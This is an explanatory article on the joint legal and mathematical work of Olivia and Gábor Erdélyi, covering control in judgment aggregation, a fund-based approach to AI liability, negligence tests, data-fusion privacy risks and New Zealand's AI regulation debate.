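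## What has she argued with Gábor Erdélyi about liability, data and New Zealand law?

Gábor Erdélyi is a mathematician at the University of Canterbury and, according to the university's *Maths and science-driven AI rules aim to protect society* (2024), Olivia Erdélyi's husband. Their joint work covers AI liability, privacy and New Zealand's AI policy, and includes one paper that is mostly computer science.

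They wrote that paper with three computer scientists, Dorothea Baumeister, Jörg Rothe and Ann-Kathrin Selker. Baumeister, Gábor Erdélyi and colleagues (2020) study judgment aggregation, the pooling of yes-or-no opinions. In their example, a company hires only people with an outstanding degree in a relevant field, and a committee of three considers an applicant. The first member thinks the applicant meets both requirements, the second accepts only the field, and the third only the quality of the degree. Each requirement wins by two votes to one, yet only one member would hire the applicant. The committee can avoid this contradiction by voting only on the requirements and deriving the decision from them, in which case the applicant gets the job.

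An outsider who opposes the applicant could now remove the first two members and leave the decision to the third. Olivia Erdélyi and her four co-authors call such moves "control" and ask how hard it is for a computer to find one that works. Most versions of the problem are NP-complete, as Selker (2021) reports in *Voting and Judgment Aggregation*, the thesis in which she reprinted the paper, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This difficulty gives only limited protection against control, because many real cases may be easy to solve, and those with a committee of three always are. The paper's legal examples come from jury selection and international arbitration, where a party may want extra arbitrators, hoping to name a sympathetic one. These examples probably came from Olivia Erdélyi, the only lawyer among the five. Joint authorship does not show how much of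 the mathematics is hers.

### Liability for harm that nobody could foresee

The pair's main proposal is a fund for people harmed by AI. Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi (2020) presented *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* at a conference in New York and published a much longer journal version the following year. They ask, for example, who should pay when a driverless car hits a pedestrian, or when a bank's lending system unexpectedly discriminates against customers.

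Their argument depends on foreseeability, the legal test of whether a person could reasonably have expected the harm. In the journal version, Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi (2021) compare several legal systems and find the test in every main kind of liability. Under the UN convention on international sales contracts, a seller who breaks a contract owes damages even if not at fault, but only for losses the seller foresaw or should have foreseen. In tort law, which covers harm between people who may be strangers, negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, and no one has to guard against dangers a sensible person would not expect. Criminal law mostly punishes people who foresaw the harm they might do. When it punishes people who did not, a legislature has foreseen the danger and made the conduct a crime.

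They also find the test in strict liability, which applies without fault, for instance to people who keep dangerous animals. Keepers are liable because they control a source of danger, and Erdélyi and Erdélyi reason that nobody can control a danger that is impossible to recognise.

Some machine-learning systems do not fit this pattern, because they pick up statistical associations that their designers did not choose or notice. In one experiment, researchers trained a system on ten pictures of wolves with snow in the background and ten of huskies without it. The system learned to detect snow, so it classified huskies in snow as wolves. In another, glasses with colourful frames caused a facial recognition system to give wrong answers, often with high confidence. In a third, changes too small for people to see led a system to label a school bus an ostrich.

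These examples show that AI systems can fail in surprising ways, but they are weaker evidence that the resulting harm is unforeseeable in law. For strict liability, as the authors note, common-law courts ask only whether the defendant could foresee the type of harm. The maker of a driverless car may not know which odd image the car will misread, but knows that such an error can make it hit someone. Each published failure also makes similar ones easier to foresee. The gap is therefore probably narrower than the paper implies, and it changes over time. The authors accept that regulators would have to keep reassessing which technologies fall into it.

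Even a narrow gap makes lawsuits hard to predict. One judge may award the victim nothing, while another stretches the test so that someone pays. Companies then cannot estimate what they might owe, and users cannot count on compensation. Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi rely on the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that people innovate too little when they cannot insure against uncertainty. In 2020 they called the risks of investing in and using AI "incalculable", but in 2021 they softened this to "difficult to calculate with confidence". Investors have since put enormous sums into AI without settled liability rules, so the uncertainty seems to deter investors less than the Erdélyis feared. It may still deter more cautious users, such as hospitals.

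### A change to the negligence test

Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi disagree both with lawyers who think the existing liability rules are adequate for AI and with those who would make AI companies strictly liable. David Vladeck, a law professor in the second group, proposed inferring liability from the harm itself when nobody can establish fault. The Erdélyis argue that courts and legislatures developed the existing rules for other circumstances, so applying them unchanged could upset the balance they strike between safety and useful activity. Blanket strict liability, in their view, would treat every AI system as dangerous and discourage innovation. They also object that it avoids the foreseeability problem without solving it, and that doing so in criminal law is incompatible with the reasons for punishing anyone.

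Their doctrinal objection is not decisive, because a legislature can change the doctrine. Their economic objection depends on how much strict liability would slow AI down, which they do not estimate.

They propose instead to amend the test for negligence in cases where the harm is foreseeable. US courts often use the Hand formula, which the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. It compares the expected harm, the probability P times the size of the loss L, with the burden B of preventing it. The defendant is negligent if

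P × L > B

Courts in some other common-law countries also weigh the social utility of the defendant's activity, U, so that the defendant is negligent only if

P × L > B + U

Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi want courts everywhere to include U explicitly and to count AI's economic and social benefits in it.

Suppose a hospital's AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a €2 million loss, and the developer skipped a €1,500 check that would have prevented it. The expected harm is €2,000, which is more than the check would have cost, so the developer was negligent. But if the court adds €800 for the system's social utility to the cost of the check, the total is €2,300, which exceeds the expected harm. The developer is then not negligent and owes nothing, so the patient bears the loss.

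The amendment therefore favours defendants. In this example it is hard to justify even on economic grounds, because society could have had both the system and the check. Utility should count only to the extent that the precaution would reduce it, for instance by delaying a life-saving product. The Erdélyis acknowledge that AI's utility would first have to be measured and divided among the companies involved, and that someone would have to work out how. Their fund would not obviously help the patient either, since they designed it for harm that is unforeseeable or too difficult to litigate.

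### How an AI guarantee scheme would work

An AI guarantee scheme would compensate people whose claims are very hard or impossible to win in court. It is modelled on guarantee schemes in finance, such as deposit insurance, which Erdélyi knew from her earlier work. People could still sue, and the scheme would serve as a fallback.

AI companies would pay for the scheme in advance, and riskier ones would pay more. Users and taxpayers would contribute nothing unless a government had a particular reason to include them. Olivia and Gábor Erdélyi lean towards compulsory membership, because the companies most likely to cause harm would otherwise be the keenest to join. Each sector would have its own scheme, at least at first, within the agency that already regulates it. Soul Machines, where Olivia Erdélyi was working at the time, would presumably have contributed.

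Anyone with a grievance under contract, tort or, in suitable cases, criminal law could claim from the scheme. The Erdélyis leave open how much it would pay, though they mention the common view that guarantee schemes should cover only substantial losses.

The levies could also serve wider policy goals. If safer companies paid less, they would have a reason to become even safer. A government could also use the fund to pass some of the gains from AI to people who lose out because of it. The Erdélyis cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that innovation can make society worse off unless rules spread its benefits. Sharing the gains this way would make the levy more like a tax, and it would be much less clear who was entitled to the money.

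A driverless car might hit a cyclist because its vision system misread an unusual pattern on her jacket, leaving her with losses of €200,000. In court, she would have to show that the system caused the crash, which would probably mean paying an expert to examine the car's software and records. She would also have to show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. The manufacturer could reply that years of testing never revealed this fault and that nobody could have foreseen it. The case might take years. She would get nothing if the judge agreed with the manufacturer, but might recover everything if the judge thought a car maker should expect collisions.

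Under the scheme, the injured person would file a claim with the transport regulator's fund and explain why she deserved compensation. She would presumably still have to show that the AI system had caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer could have foreseen it. If she accepted the fund's offer, she would give up her right to sue. Otherwise she could appeal or go to court. The manufacturer's levy might rise the next year.

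The Erdélyis take this procedure from the legal scholar Tracy Pearl, who in 2018 proposed a US fund for victims of driverless-car crashes. A tax on buyers and sellers would finance Pearl's fund, which would cover only injuries and deaths.

In New Zealand, the accident compensation scheme would cover the cyclist's injuries without a lawsuit or an AI fund. Since 1974 the scheme has paid for personal injuries regardless of fault, and injured people cannot sue for compensatory damages. An AI fund there would matter mainly for financial loss, discrimination and damaged property.

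### Objections and later proposals

An AI fund would create the same moral hazard as guarantee schemes in finance. Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi say that no-fault insurance encourages carelessness, and they rely mainly on risk-based levies to prevent it. But these levies work only if the fund can tell which companies are riskier, which is difficult when the scheme exists for harm that nobody foresaw. The Erdélyis suggest basing contributions on the awards that companies might face in court, though they also say these are hard to predict. A workable scheme would probably have to use past claims, as motor insurers do. A company's record gives some indication of its total claims next year, even though nobody can foresee a particular crash, but a new industry would have few past claims to use.

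The authors would have the sector's regulator set the levy. They want to avoid conflicts of interest while drawing on the industry's expertise and keeping its costs low. Companies would lobby for low levies, but most future victims do not know that they will need the fund, so they have no reason to lobby.

Olivia and Gábor Erdélyi also thought it highly unlikely that a wave of claims would empty an AI fund the way a banking crisis can empty a deposit insurance fund. That assumption looks less safe now that products in many sectors run on the same few models, because a single fault in one of them could harm many people at once.

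Later scholarship has made the idea more concrete. One design for an EU fund would cover only physical and psychological injury from systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and would leave property damage and financial loss to the courts. Victims would not have to prove that the system was defective. The system's provider would pay into the fund, or its distributor would if the provider was outside the EU. After compensating a victim, the fund might be able to recover the money from a legally responsible company, which would preserve some of the incentive to take care. One precedent is the international fund for oil spills from tankers, which large oil importers finance to compensate victims when the shipowner's liability does not cover all the damage. The design still needs an economic study of whether it would encourage innovation or weaken prevention.

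### EU liability law in 2026

The EU has so far chosen liability over a fund. From 9 December 2026, its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) explains that companies that sell defective AI systems will be liable without fault, as kettle manufacturers already are. While they control the software, they can also be liable for a faulty update or for failing to provide a security update. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put the necessary bill before parliament.

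The directive goes further towards strict liability than Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi wanted, though only for defective products. It also leaves open part of the gap they described. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive also doesn't cover money that an AI agent loses for its user, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. ActuIA gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves such losses with the customer.

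The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. By October 2026, calls for such a law had resumed, partly because of recent incidents involving AI agents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) spoke with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the remaining gaps, including how to divide responsibility among the companies that build and supply a system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties allied with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed about whether to bring the rules back.

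### Merged data and swing voters

Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi see a similar gap in privacy law. Most privacy laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), apply only to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. In *Data Fusion Challenges Privacy* (2021), they and Andreas Kempa-Liehr, an engineering scientist at the University of Auckland, argue that this leaves people exposed when companies merge datasets that look harmless separately.

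Their model has two databases. One holds a demographic index A for each person, and the other an index B of the person's activity on a social network. Everyone will vote yes or no on some issue. B alone is useless for predicting the vote, since about half of the people at any level of B will vote yes. Together, however, A and B define a curve:

V(x) = x⁴/4 − Ax − Bx²/2

Here x is the person's leaning, negative for no and positive for yes. The curve is like a landscape in which a ball rolls into a nearby valley and stays there. It has two valleys when B is positive and |A| is less than 2(B/3)^(3/2), and one otherwise. If the ball rests at X, the probability of a yes vote is 1/(1 + e^(−σX)), where σ sets how strongly the leaning affects the vote.

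If σ is 2, a person with A = 0.5 and B = 1.5 has valleys at x = −1 and x ≈ 1.37. In the left valley, the person has about a 12% chance of voting yes. If a campaign changes the person's behaviour on the network so that B falls to 1, the left valley disappears, the ball rolls to x ≈ 1.19, and the chance of a yes vote rises to about 92%. A campaign with both databases can work out who is near such a tipping point and how large a push each person needs.

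Erdélyi and colleagues simulated 1,000 such people. They built the effect into the formula, so the simulation illustrates a possibility and is not evidence about real voters. The model also assumes that a campaign can change B and that opinions will follow. To merge the databases, someone must be able to match each person's two records, which truly anonymous data would not allow.

A simpler example in the paper is more convincing. A company's monthly bulletin gives the number of employees and the number who earn more than $500,000. One employee leaves, nobody joins, and both figures fall by one. Any reader who knows who left can now tell that this person earned more than $500,000, although the bulletin named nobody.

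Their real-world example is Cambridge Analytica, the consulting firm that used Facebook data to target voters in the 2016 US election. The firm paid roughly 300,000 people to fill in an anonymous personality survey. To be paid, they had to log in to Facebook and give the survey app access to their accounts, which linked their answers to their names and exposed their friends' data. The firm added consumer data from elsewhere and trained a model to infer personality from Facebook activity, so it could profile voters who had never seen the survey. Participants lost their anonymity through the login, whereas the university's publicity suggests that AI identified them from anonymous data.

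The authors test each step against the GDPR, although it did not apply to these events. They conclude that the survey would have fallen outside it and that broad terms and conditions could have made the later steps lawful. The first conclusion is debatable, because the GDPR covers data if someone is reasonably likely to identify the person it relates to, and the app was set up to link the answers to accounts. The authors also attribute the election result to the firm's advertising, a strong claim that they do little to support.

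They recommend that privacy law cover all data, personal or not, and that regulators concentrate on the riskiest kinds of processing. Under the first proposal, companies would need consent for anonymised data too, which they hope would make people more cautious. Yet they argue that most people cannot judge what will happen to their data however clearly a company explains it, which is a reason to doubt that more consent forms would help. The second proposal relies less on individual judgment, but they admit that rating the risk of each use of data is hard. They also admit that automating consent through a central database of people's preferences could create a "surveillance nightmare".

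### Binding rules for New Zealand

In their December article *AI regulation*, Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi (2024) describe New Zealand as a latecomer. The EU had passed its AI Act, China had adopted several AI laws, and US states had begun to legislate, but New Zealand had neither an AI strategy nor any law specific to AI. The article surveys the domestic organisations and initiatives from which future rules might come.

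Erdélyi had already said in the University of Canterbury's report that March that it was wise to wait for some international consensus, but that New Zealand also needed "some binding laws that provide protection for people which we can litigate". She thought existing laws could be adapted up to a point, but found it very hard to predict what a court would decide without a reasonably clear provision on AI. The same worry led her to propose the fund.

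In August 2025 more than twenty AI experts called on the government to regulate AI. In comments for the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT Q&A* (2025), Erdélyi called regulation "an urgent task" and recommended learning from the EU's AI Act and international technical standards. Her reasons were largely economic, and she argued that legal uncertainty was keeping businesses from adopting AI. She also warned that too much regulation, or the wrong kind, would do harm.

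The government also wants businesses to use more AI, but it draws the opposite conclusion. In July 2024 the responsible minister, Judith Collins, proposed a "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based approach", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *From innovation to implementation* (2024). The government would rely on existing laws as guardrails and add new rules only to unlock innovation or deal with acute risks. The case for this approach is that general laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, already apply to AI, while new rules may burden companies before anyone knows which are necessary.

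Ali Knott, a professor of AI at Victoria University of Wellington, took a position in between. Knott told the Science Media Centre that New Zealand did not need its own AI Act to govern how multinational companies develop their systems, a task better suited to groups of countries. But Knott did want a national body to coordinate laws on how people use AI within New Zealand.

On 8 July 2025, the government published its first AI strategy, which contained no regulations, along with guidance for businesses. Until then, New Zealand had been the only OECD country without one, as DLA Piper noted in *Quick on the uptake* (2025). The Lawyer Mag reported in *New Zealand's first AI strategy announced* that Shane Reti, by then the minister, estimated AI could add $76 billion to the economy by 2038.

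Simpson Grierson's *Regulating AI in New Zealand and abroad* lists smaller steps, including an expert panel on AI in the public service and a privacy code for biometric technology such as facial recognition. The Privacy Commissioner issued the binding code under the existing Privacy Act, which lends some support to the government's view that current law can cover AI. But the code applies to only one kind of technology, and New Zealand still has no general AI law. In August 2026, The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* found that the political parties had proposed little AI policy. Warner (2026) writes in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that organisations have had to work out for themselves what responsible use requires.
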